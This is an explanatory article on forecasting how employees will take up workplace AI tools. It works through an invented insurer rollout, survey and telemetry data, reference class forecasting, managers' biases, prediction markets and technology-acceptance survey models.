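# Forecasting How Employees Will Respond to AI Tools Before They Are Deployed

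## What has to be forecast and why it is difficult

Employers that introduce an AI tool, such as an assistant that drafts letters or an agent that writes software, commit money to licences, training and new rules before they know what their staff will do with it. Some employees take the tool up at once, some ignore it and some pretend to use it. Forecasting employee response means estimating, before deployment, what people will do and feel when the tool arrives and what will happen to their work. The subject draws on organisational psychology, the economics of new technology, the statistics of cause and effect and, more recently, language models that researchers prompt to answer as particular workers would.

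In a rollout, an employer introduces a tool to everyone who is meant to use it, along with training, rules and incentives. Many employers first run a pilot, a time-limited trial with part of the staff, to help them decide what to do about the rest. Adoption starts with having access to the tool and moves through first use and regular use to work that depends on it, though people can stop at any stage.

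### The outcomes

Take an invented insurer. On 2 March 2026 it gave 400 claims handlers an assistant for drafting letters and told them to send it at least twenty prompts a week. A sister office went on doing the same work without the tool. By the four weeks ending 31 May, the position was this:

| Outcome | Meaning | Result at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Opening the tool at least once | 368 of 400 handlers (92%) |
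| Regular use | Coming back to it week after week | 260 handlers (65%) prompted it in all four weeks |
| Depth of use | How much of a person's work runs through it | 11% of letters began as a draft from the tool |
| Avoidance | Having access and suitable work, and doing the work without the tool | 72 handlers (18%) |
| Gaming | Meeting a usage target without the useful work behind it | 90 of the 260 regular users hit the target and put no draft into a letter |
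| Output | Quantity and quality of work | Claims closed per handler rose 5%; at the sister office, 4% |
| Engagement | How involved people feel in their work | Fell from 3.9 to 3.6 out of 5; at the sister office, from 3.9 to 3.7 |
| Trust | Confidence in the tool, and in management's reasons for bringing it in | The share who believed management would not use the logs to cut jobs fell from 60% to 41% |

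Both figures are correct, but a board that hears only the 92% will buy more licences, while one that also hears about the letters will ask why almost nine in ten still start without the tool. Anyone who tracks this rollout by counting prompts will miss the gaming, because the 90 handlers are producing the prompts being counted.

Researchers categorize employees' responses to AI tools in slightly different ways. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026), in *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, reviewed 197 scholarly articles and distinguished acceptance (willingness to use a tool), adoption (defined narrowly as the decision to implement it or sign up) and usage (how often and how intensively people work with it). They warn that adoption in this sense does not guarantee meaningful use.

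The distinction matters for forecasting because a measure that predicts one outcome may not predict another. *Safety First* (2026) examined psychological safety, the sense that one can ask questions and make mistakes at work without punishment. Each extra point on the scale was associated with 30% higher odds of having adopted AI tools, which would raise a 50% chance of adoption to about 56%. Among people who had already adopted, psychological safety did not significantly predict how often they used AI, and its relation to how long they had used it was close to zero. A weak link with frequency remains possible, since the confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.18. But these results give employers little basis for using psychological safety to forecast how deeply employees will use AI after adopting it.

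### How far AI use at work has spread

National figures show the same gap between occasional and regular use. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running set of indicators from polls of US employees, 53% said in August 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries.

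The share of work hours that involve AI is lower still. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on a separate national survey of adults under 65, estimated that 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026, but that 5.3% of all work hours involved it. If users work average hours, they use it for about 13% of their working time, or about five hours in a 40-hour week.

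Reported AI use is lower among businesses than among employees. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 19.8% had done so in the period ending 3 May. By early December the figure had reached 25.0%, according to a Goldman Sachs note cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

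Other counts differ widely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's May figure with two others. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. In payment data from Ramp, a spending platform, 55.9% of US businesses paid for an AI product in September. These figures are compatible because they describe different populations and count different things, but they are easy to confuse. Gallup reports that 49% of *employees* say their organisation has integrated AI, and a few lines later on the same page describes this as 49% of *organisations*. The two shares may differ widely, because large firms use AI more and employ more people.

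Survey wording matters as much as the population surveyed. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about AI in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts both versions. Among firms with 250 or more employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026, but nobody can say how much of that increase was new use. Under the newer wording, the share rose to about 41% by October. Since 19 October 2026 the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", after an executive order changed the government's vocabulary, so the series may have another break.

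### From a vague question to a checkable forecast

"Will staff accept it?" has no answer that could embarrass anyone. After the rollout, the project's friends will point to the log-ins and its critics to the letters. To be of any use, the question needs a population, a measure, a date and a probability. It also needs a condition, namely which rollout the forecast assumes. For the insurer, a forecast written in February might have read:

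*If the company sets a target of twenty prompts a week, then at least 45% of the 400 handlers on the payroll on 2 March 2026 will send at least one letter that began as a draft from the tool in each of the four weeks ending 31 May 2026. Probability: 60%.*

Each phrase in that wording prevents a misleading result. Fixing the payroll date stops the percentage from improving just because reluctant staff leave. Counting letters instead of prompts stops people from inflating their usage with needless prompts. Measuring only the final four weeks excludes use driven by curiosity in the first fortnight.

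Suppose that all 170 regular users who were not gaming the target met this test. That is 42.5% of the 400, so the event did not happen. Such forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here the score is 0.6² = 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by answering 50% to everything. If the forecaster had instead given 60% to "at least 45% will prompt the tool every week", the event would have happened and the score would have been (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, a difference due entirely to the choice of measure.

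A single missed forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. Judging that skill requires many forecasts, which is a reason to record several for each rollout, covering different outcomes, offices and dates.

### The rollouts nobody sees

Even a checkable forecast of what will happen under the chosen plan doesn't show whether another plan would have gone better, which is what managers most want to know. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) describes a company weighing three rollout strategies. The company has to pick one, carry it out and wait months for results, and it never learns how the other two would have worked with the same workforce.

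Suppose the insurer's plan A is voluntary use with training, and its plan B is the weekly target. For each handler, Y(A) is 1 if she would become a regular user under plan A and 0 if not, and Y(B) is defined the same way for plan B. The effect of the target on her, compared with voluntary use, is Y(B) − Y(A). The insurer chose B, so it observes Y(B) but never Y(A). In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this inability to observe both outcomes for the same person the fundamental problem of causal inference. Switching her to plan A later would not reveal Y(A), because by then she would have three months' experience of the tool and an opinion of the target.

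Experiments solve part of the problem. If the insurer assigns plans to many offices at random, the difference between the two groups estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the plan changes the outcome on average. Suppose 40% of employees become regular users under A and 45% under B. The target may have turned five in every hundred employees into regular users and put nobody off, or it may have turned fifteen into regular users and put off ten who would otherwise have become regular users. An employer would act very differently in these two cases, but both produce the same percentages. Forecasting how individuals will respond requires knowing which case is true, and even a perfect experiment on averages cannot fully establish that.

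Comparing the same staff before and after a rollout is weaker still. The insurer's engagement score fell by 0.3 points, but it also fell by 0.2 at the office without the tool, so the rollout explains at most 0.1 points of the drop. *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* (Harter, 2026) reported a national low in October 2026. An employer that launched a tool that year and surveyed only its own staff, once before and once after, could easily have attributed a national trend to its software.

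### Why people in the same job respond differently

Employees' tasks only partly predict whether they will use an AI tool, so a forecaster needs to know much more than their job titles. Economists have built "exposure scores" that rate occupations and tasks, roughly by how much of the work AI can do well. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these scores with the use that workers reported in a national survey. Depending on the score, exposure accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Adoption tended to be lower than predicted in clerical jobs, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills, and higher in jobs with a lot of autonomy. The paper describes adoption as "widespread but shallow" because it reaches many occupations and tasks, but within most of them fewer than half of workers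 use the technology.

Employees' responses also depend on incentives, including how they think using AI will affect their reputation. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. An evaluator's marks helped decide who would return for double pay. For some workers, chosen at random, the evaluator saw only their accuracy; for others the evaluator also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator couldn't see it and 26.2% when the evaluator could, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Both groups used the same tool, and Almog had told everyone that evaluators would judge expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. Reassuring the evaluators about the workers' track record, and letting the workers know it, did not help.

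Almog's evidence comes from a half-hour job for a stranger, which is very different from a career, but Almog thinks the effect would be larger in ordinary workplaces, where the criteria are less explicit. It could also reverse where managers reward visible use, in which case employees might game their usage. A forecast therefore needs to account for who will see the usage logs, because this changes behaviour. Fear of losing one's job also affects how employees respond. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell rank it second only to trust among the individual factors in the literature, so the same assistant may be received differently in a firm that has just announced layoffs.

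An employee's response may also depend on what colleagues do. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) followed Microsoft's rollout of tools that write and run code from a text terminal. Engineers' odds of trying one of these tools, GitHub Copilot CLI, were up to 54% higher when at least a quarter of their regular code-review partners had recently used it than when none had. An increase of that size would raise a 20% chance of trying it to about 28%. Continued use followed a similar pattern. Some of this may reflect shared work rather than influence, since people who review each other's code tend to have similar problems to solve. But if even half of it is influence, forecasters cannot simply add up individual forecasts, because each person's response changes the chances that colleagues will use the tool.

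Such effects are hard to measure when few people have the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office work, compared employees who had more close coworkers with licences against those who had fewer. Even in the group with more, only 37% of close coworkers had access on average, and the paper acknowledges that it may have missed team-level changes. The experiment did not observe an office where everybody had the tool.

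The tools also change. Vaid and Whillans note that new models and layered products arrive faster than organisations can absorb them. By September, a supplier may have rebuilt the product that a forecast made in March was about, and staff who gave up on the spring version may like the autumn one. These changes are hard to see when a product keeps its name. The Copilot in the office-work experiment and the Copilot in Microsoft's 2026 rollout have little in common except the brand, so a finding about "Copilot" needs a version and a date before anyone uses it in a forecast.

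### A claim about present practice

Vaid and Whillans, two researchers at Harvard Business School, write that employers currently base decisions about AI rollouts on intuition, late pilot data and backward-looking surveys. They also claim that no prospective method exists to predict how individual employees will respond over time, and they propose to fill the gap with simulated employees, which are language models seeded with data about real staff.

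The diagnosis is plausible, but they cite little good evidence for it. Their source for the claim about intuition is a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article, and their source for the claim about surveys is a review of diary methods from the same year. Both are too old to show how companies choose AI rollouts today. They are also building the kind of platform they say is missing, so they have a stake in the diagnosis. Their account of backward-looking surveys does fit some of the best-known evidence. Gallup finds that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely to use AI frequently. Managers' support may increase use, or managers may become more supportive of tools their teams already like. An employer planning a rollout needs to know which explanation is right.

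Vaid and Whillans' claim that no method exists depends heavily on the words "individual" and "over time", because forecasts of totals do exist and some are fairly accurate. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and Lichtenberg reports that actual use in late 2026 was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. That error is small given that AI use was changing, but the total can be close even when individual firms predict wrongly, since a firm that planned to use AI and never did cancels out one that had no plans and started anyway. Refuting the claim would require forecasts for particular employees, written down before deployment and covering several later dates, that are more accurate than giving every employee the same average chance.

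## First estimates from base rates and from managers' judgement

The easiest way to forecast a rollout is to look at how similar ones turned out. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, and a forecaster can use it before anyone has surveyed an employee or installed the tool. Managers' judgement is almost as easy to get, and managers know the office, the people and the plan. When the two disagree, the base rate is usually the better place to start, though good base rates for AI tools are hard to find.

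### Reference class forecasting

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished information about the case at hand from information about outcomes in similar cases. They argued that people rely mainly on the details of the case, even when those details are scanty and unreliable. Planners, for example, consider each thing that could go wrong, find it unlikely and conclude that the plan will hold. But if ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of delaying a rollout, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

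Kahneman once joined a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel, and each member wrote down how long the work would take. The estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert drew on what he knew about comparable teams only when a colleague asked how they had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story from a 2003 article by Lovallo and Kahneman, who called the team's own estimates the inside view and the expert's recollection of other teams the outside view.

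Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, helped turn the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of past cases that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to resemble the new case.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new case in that distribution, moving it away from the middle only for known differences.

The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric dam, suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. Few employers have introduced that many AI tools. Flyvbjerg concedes that the reference class is harder to choose when a technology is new and unfamiliar.

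When past projects are too different to compare directly, Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the quantity being forecast. The costs of developing two unrelated products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they went over budget can be compared because both reflect how realistic the planners were. An employer can do the same with its own software launches by calculating what fraction of the planned users each one reached. This can be useful even for tools as different as a payroll system and a language model, because the same department may have written both plans. If the employer's median launch reached 60% of the planned number of regular users, and the plan for a new AI assistant is to reach 200, the starting forecast is 120.

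IT projects also show why a forecaster needs the whole distribution of outcomes. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects, but one in six overran by an average of 200%. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, so a planner who knew only the median would think IT budgets were reliable. A small number of disasters pulled the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost up to 1.8, which on its own would wrongly suggest that almost every project overruns.

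The 2022 sample also leaves out cancelled projects, because organisations tend not to track their final costs. Reference classes for AI rollouts are likely to omit them too. A company that drops an AI assistant after four months has little reason to publish a case study, so a reference class built from published case studies will overstate how often rollouts succeed.

The evidence for reference class forecasting is weaker than its reputation suggests. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Flyvbjerg cites an experiment with new college students, who expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Students who first had to report their own entrance scores and those of their peers gave ratings 20% lower, which were still too high. Flyvbjerg also advised the British government on its version of the method, so he isn't a neutral judge of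 it. None of these sources tests whether the method predicts how employees respond to software. The best argument for using it there is that it takes an afternoon and rules out wild estimates.

### A worked example with depth of use

Suppose the insurer from the previous section plans to give its drafting assistant to 300 underwriting staff in January 2027 and wants to know how many will have made it part of their daily work by June. *Productivity Lab Findings* (Altemus, 2026) offers a possible reference class of 120,620 workers at 1,009 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Altemus works for ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors what people do on their work computers. The table applies the shares she reports to the insurer's 300 staff.

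| Stage | What the software recorded | Share of all workers | Share of AI users | Out of 300 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | Little or no AI use | 57.4% | – | 172 |
| 1. Research assistance | Sporadic use, or regular use with little time in AI applications | 26.8% | 62.8% | 80 |
| 2. Task execution | Daily use with moderate time in them, or fewer daily interactions | 13.9% | 32.6% | 42 |
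| 3. Workflow integration | Frequent daily use, with more than 10% of active time in them | 2.0% | 4.6% | 6 |

The starting forecast is therefore that six people will use the assistant deeply. The 2% is a share of everyone ActivTrak monitored, including people who did not use AI. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) mistakenly cites it as a share of AI users, for whom the figure is 4.6%.

The forecaster then adjusts for known differences. All 300 underwriters will have the assistant, but some workers in ActivTrak's data may have had no AI tool from their employer. In the insurer's claims office, 65% of staff prompted the assistant every week, and 42.5% did so without gaming the target. If the share of underwriters who become users is between those figures, 128 to 195 people will use the assistant, and 4.6% of them is 6 to 9 people.

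Growth over time makes a bigger difference. ActivTrak's stage 3 group grew by 36% in a single quarter, from 1,739 people to 2,369. Four more quarters at that rate would multiply it by 3.4 and raise the forecast to between 20 and 31 people. One quarter is a weak basis for extrapolation, so a cautious forecaster might assume that deep use doubles, to 12 to 18 people, within a wider range of 6 to 31. Even 31 people would be only about 10% of the department. If the business case for the licences depends on 100 deep users, its author should explain why these underwriters will be so unusual.

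The range is still narrower than the data justify, because ActivTrak pools workers from all 1,009 organisations and does not publish how much the organisations differ. Perhaps nearly every employer has about 2% of its staff at stage 3, or perhaps most have none and a few have 20%. The insurer needs to know which pattern holds because it is a single organisation.

The workers also all belong to organisations that chose to monitor their staff, and those organisations may not resemble other employers. The measure counts time spent inside an AI application, so it could miss an assistant built into an underwriting system, or an agent that works for an hour after one short instruction. A different measure would give a different base rate. Young describes a Microsoft scheme that defines a Copilot "power user" as someone who has used it in at least nine of the past twelve weeks and averages fifteen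 or more actions a week. If each prompt counts as an action, the 90 handlers who gamed the insurer's target of twenty prompts a week would qualify as power users within nine weeks.

ActivTrak's interpretation of its own data needs checking too. The company's press release (ActivTrak, 2026) describes advanced use as a permanent habit, and its chief executive, Farris (2026), writes in *ActivTrak CEO* that almost nobody who becomes a deep user goes back. But only about 70% of users at stage 3, the highest stage measured, were still there a quarter later, so the other 30% must have dropped to a lower stage. If that rate held and nobody returned to stage 3, about half of the users there in June would be at a lower stage by December.

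Altemus and Farris also draw different conclusions from the same result. About 69% of stage 3 users worked what ActivTrak considers a healthy number of productive hours, compared with 75% at stage 2 and 69% among non-users. Altemus takes the stage 3 figure as a sign of efficiency because those users also had shorter working days, while Farris takes it as a reason for most employers to aim for stage 2. We cannot tell from the data which interpretation is right, because we do not know what these people would have done without AI.

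Now suppose the head of underwriting disagrees with the base rate. She knows her staff, and she expects half of them to reach stage 2 or 3, against 16% in the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure gives her opinion some weight, but only as much as her record deserves:

*corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive forecast − class average)*

Here ρ is the correlation between her past forecasts and the outcomes. It is 0 if her forecasts are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Few managers have kept records of both, but Kahneman and Tversky offer a rough substitute. The manager estimates how often she could correctly say which of two departments would use a tool more, and ρ is taken to be twice that proportion minus 1. If she would be right 65% of the time, ρ is 0.3 and the corrected forecast is 16 + 0.3 × (50 − 16), or about 26%.

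Her knowledge of the department reduces the uncertainty even less. Under standard statistical assumptions, it multiplies the width of the range of likely outcomes by √(1 − ρ²), which here is 0.95, so the range is only 5% narrower.

An enthusiastic manager will object that this procedure almost never predicts an outstanding success. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. The manager would do better to argue for a higher ρ, and that argument depends on how well managers and other experts actually predict.

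### What leaders know about their staff

There is a serious case for trusting managers over base rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI is changing so fast that extrapolating from the recent past is prone to large errors, and that historical analogies may mislead. The paper also argues that knowledge of how AI will work out is spread across the economy, and that senior executives are likely to be well informed about their own firms.

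Executives, however, do not seem well informed about how staff feel. *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They’re Wrong* (Lovich, Meier and Taylor, 2025) reports a survey of 1,400 US employees. In it, 76% of executives said their employees felt enthusiastic about adopting AI, while 31% of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) said they were enthusiastic.

The article concludes that leaders are wrong by a factor of more than two, but the 76% is the share of executives who said their workforce was enthusiastic overall, not their estimate of how many employees were. An executive who believed that 55% of staff were enthusiastic might well have given that answer, and would have been wrong by 24 points. Most executives in the survey still seem to have misjudged the majority view, but measuring the size of their error would require asking them for a percentage and comparing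 it with their own staff's answers.

A later survey by Asana, which sells work-management software, found a smaller gap on a different question. It asked 300 Australian executives and 700 office workers how well their organisations were putting AI to use. Executives gave an average score of 75.2 out of 100 and workers gave 58.2 (Human Resources Director, *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction*, 2026; Lagonsin, *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*, 2026). The gap was 11.6 points in organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 22.5 points in larger ones, which is consistent with leaders losing touch as the distance from their staff grows. Among executives, 61% said that leadership had full visibility into day-to-day AI use, compared with 36% of workers.

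The gap alone doesn't show who is right. Executives were also more likely to report that AI had raised revenue, and they are in a better position to judge revenue effects. But workers know better whether people use a tool day to day, which is what an adoption forecast predicts.

In RSM (2026), a consultancy's survey of senior leaders at mid-sized companies, 85% agreed that executives at their organisation were more enthusiastic about AI than employees were. So a leader may well know that staff are less enthusiastic than executives and still overestimate their staff's enthusiasm.

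### What executives expect from AI

Executives' forecasts about their own firms are harder to assess, because most cover periods that have not ended yet. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts the average productivity gain over that period at 0.29%. The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

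They may be right, since the tools have improved a great deal, but their firms' history gave them very little basis for that number. They also had little personal experience with AI. Nearly 70% of them used it at work for less than an hour a week, including 28% who never used it, according to Fortune (2026).

US executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while US employees at the same time predicted that it would raise employment by 0.5%. At least one group is wrong, and employers should care about the disagreement before the outcome is known in 2029, because staff who expect AI to create jobs may welcome a tool that they would resist if they knew what their executives were planning.

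Another survey suggests that executives' estimates of what has already happened are unreliable too. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's *AI Survey Appendix*, US finance chiefs reported that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026. The researchers calculated much smaller gains from revenue and employment data. John Graham, one of the researchers, thinks part of the gap arises because revenue takes time to catch up, but he allows that the finance chiefs may be optimistic (Fortune, 2026).

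Executives in one survey put the gain at 0.29% over three years, while those in the other put it at 1.8% in a single year. The surveys differ in their samples and wording, but the gap is still large. Before starting from an executive's estimate, a forecaster should ask how the executive arrived at it.

### Can experts predict what a tool will do?

The best-known test of predictions about an AI tool comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, chance decided whether the programmer could use AI. Take a task that would last 100 minutes without it:

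| Who estimated, and when | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 62 |
| The programmers, beforehand | 76 |
| The programmers, afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The slowdown applied to the tools of early 2025 and to programmers who knew their code unusually well, and METR's 2026 follow-up pointed towards a speed-up. The errors of judgement are still instructive. Both groups of outside experts had wrongly predicted that AI would speed up the work. Doing the tasks themselves barely changed the programmers' minds, and they still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. An employer that judges a tool by asking its users whether it helped could be misled in the same way.

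Research on other kinds of experiment has more mixed results. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 schemes of pay and encouragement. They told 208 academic experts how three of the schemes had turned out and asked them to predict the other 15. The experts' average forecast closely tracked the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Neither academic rank nor citations predicted who would be accurate. Non-experts made larger errors but ranked the schemes about as accurately as the experts did.

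*Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021), by Katy Milkman and colleagues, found much less forecasting skill. A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same population. This one compared 54 programmes to encourage exercise among more than 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Members of the public, public-health academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects, but they failed to identify the programmes that worked best. Milkman's team later tested 22 text messages encouraging pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccination, and neither experts nor laypeople predicted which message would work best.

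The tasks probably explain the difference. DellaVigna and Pope's schemes ranged from no extra pay to generous pay, so some effects were large and easy to rank. Their forecasters also had three real results to work from, which amounted to a small base rate. Milkman's programmes resembled one another, and their effects differed little.

If that is right, an employer can give some weight to managers' predictions that a rollout with training time and bonuses will beat one with neither. But they are unlikely to know which of two launch emails will get more people to open the tool, so the employer would do better to send each email to a different group and compare the results. The ρ in Kahneman and Tversky's formula therefore depends on the question as well as on the manager.

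### Why managers don't hear the truth

Managers miss some things because their staff have reasons not to tell them. David Atkin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), a study of football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. They invented a tool for cutting the pieces of a ball with less wasted synthetic leather, and gave it to a random selection of firms. The tool would have saved nearly all of them money, but few were using it after 15 months.

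Pay explained much of this. Firms typically paid cutters by the piece, so the cutters earned nothing from saving material and lost pay at first because the new tool slowed them down. Some of them misinformed the owners about the tool's value, and the owners, who did not cut leather themselves, had little way to check.

The researchers then chose a random selection of the firms that had received the tool, and offered one cutter and one printer at each about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the new technique. The payment was small for the firm but significantly raised adoption. An owner who had forecast adoption from the savings alone would have greatly overestimated it. If the owner had asked the cutters instead, their answers would have led him or her to conclude that the tool was no good.

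With AI tools, employees may instead have reasons to overstate their support. Human Resources Director's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* interviews two Harvard Business School professors, Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang, who describe "symbolic adoption", in which staff agree in meetings and then avoid the tool. They think the cause is a threat to people's sense of their own competence. For example, a recruiter whose software now draws up the shortlist keeps the job and the title but begins to doubt the value of their expertise. The interview contains no measure of how common this is, but a manager who bases a forecast on the mood of the launch meeting will count these employees as supporters.

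Managers' interests can also bias their estimates. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which people overstate a project's benefits to win funding over rival projects. The outside view can correct honest optimism, but someone who inflates the numbers on purpose can also pick a flattering reference class, so the person who wants the budget should not choose the class.

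Middle managers can also change the outcome they are forecasting. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three short videos. Those who saw evidence that AI could displace workers became much less inclined to adopt AI or argue for it. About two-thirds of them scored below the average for managers who saw a neutral video. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already believed in those benefits.

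Merritt and colleagues measured intentions a few minutes after a video, and those intentions may fade. If they last, layoff news in February could make managers' January forecast wrong, even if the tool and the training haven't changed.

### Pooling forecasts

The simplest remedy is to ask several people separately and average their answers. Suppose five managers predict what share of the underwriters will become regular users. They say 70%, 60%, 45%, 35% and 30%, and the true figure turns out to be 42%. The average forecast is 48%, which is 6 points too high, while the managers individually miss by almost 14 points on average. The gain follows from an identity:

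*squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts*

Here the squared error of the averaged forecast is 262 − 226 = 36, or 6². Averaging removes more error when the forecasts differ more, so the managers should write their numbers down before they discuss them. If the most senior person speaks first in a meeting, the forecasts will vary less without any of them necessarily becoming more accurate.

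Averaging forecasts does not correct an error that all the forecasters share. Kahneman's colleagues wrote their estimates on separate slips of paper, as recommended here, but even the most pessimistic expected to finish in less than a third of the time the project took. They also needed to know how long similar projects had taken other teams. An employer can combine the two remedies by showing each manager the reference class and then collecting the forecasts separately.

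Anonymity helps when people are afraid to speak. A team leader who hesitates to tell the project's director that it will flop may say so if nobody can trace the forecast. But anonymity does not change people's incentives. A cutter in Sialkot would have earned less with the new tool, so he would have had a reason to disparage it even anonymously. The researchers got around this by paying workers to demonstrate the technique in front of the owner, who could then see for himself.

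A company prediction market gives people a reason to be accurate. Employees trade shares that pay, say, one euro if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a share in "at least 40% of underwriters will send a letter drafted with the assistant every week in June" trades at 35 cents, the implied probability is roughly 35%. Anyone who has better information can profit by trading, which moves the price.

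Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. They expected problems because the markets had few traders and weak incentives, and some traders had a stake in the outcome. The markets' forecasts were nevertheless more accurate than those of the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. This is a modest improvement, equivalent to reducing a typical error of 10 percentage points to about 8.7. Google's market was biased towards optimism, although its inefficiencies tended to shrink as traders gained experience.

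Those markets mostly forecast sales, demand and project deadlines. A market on employees' response to a new tool has an additional problem: the traders include the people whose behaviour settles the bet. An underwriter who has bet against the assistant can improve the odds of winning by not using it. Small stakes weaken that incentive, and one person can barely affect a result that depends on all 300 underwriters, though two colleagues could decide the result for a team of eight.

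## Asking employees what they will do

An employer can also ask the underwriters directly. A staff survey costs little, covers everyone at once and can take place before the tool arrives. But it records beliefs and intentions, and a forecaster has to infer behaviour from them. Researchers have studied the link between beliefs and intention in well over a thousand samples. They know much less about the link between intention and use, which is the source of most of the error.

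### From beliefs to intention

Most surveys of this kind derive from the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. According to *Technology Acceptance Model*, a guide from Newcastle University, Davis wanted to predict whether people would use a system and to advise managers on what they could do before introducing it. In his model, people's beliefs about how useful a tool is for their job and how easy it is to use together predict whether they intend to use it, and that intention predicts use.

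In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and colleagues merged TAM and seven other models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). The table shows UTAUT's main constructs, with survey items that *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (Wolfe, Price and colleagues, 2025) adapted to AI.

| Construct | Meaning | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The tool helps with the job | "Using AI enables me to accomplish tasks more quickly." |
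| Effort expectancy | The tool is easy to use | "Learning to operate AI is easy for me." |
| Social influence | People who matter think one should use it | "People who influence my behavior think that I should use AI." |
| Facilitating conditions | Help and equipment are available | "I have the resources necessary to use AI." |
| Behavioural intention | A plan to use it | "I intend to use AI in the next month." |

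Wolfe and colleagues wrote these items for people who already used AI. Before deployment, an employer has to reword them (for example, "I would find the assistant useful"), and most respondents are then rating a tool they have never tried.

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers average the answers for each construct and estimate two equations:

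*intention = a + b₁ × performance expectancy + b₂ × effort expectancy + b₃ × social influence + error*

*use = c + d₁ × intention + d₂ × facilitating conditions + error*

Suppose earlier rollouts gave a = 0.5 and weights of 0.55, 0.15 and 0.20. An underwriter who scores 6, 5 and 4 on the three beliefs has a predicted intention of 5.35. A colleague with the same scores except a 3 for usefulness has a predicted intention of 3.70. The equation only describes how answers vary together, so the employer can't conclude from it that convincing the colleague of the tool's usefulness would raise their intention. People may call a tool useful because they have already decided to use it.

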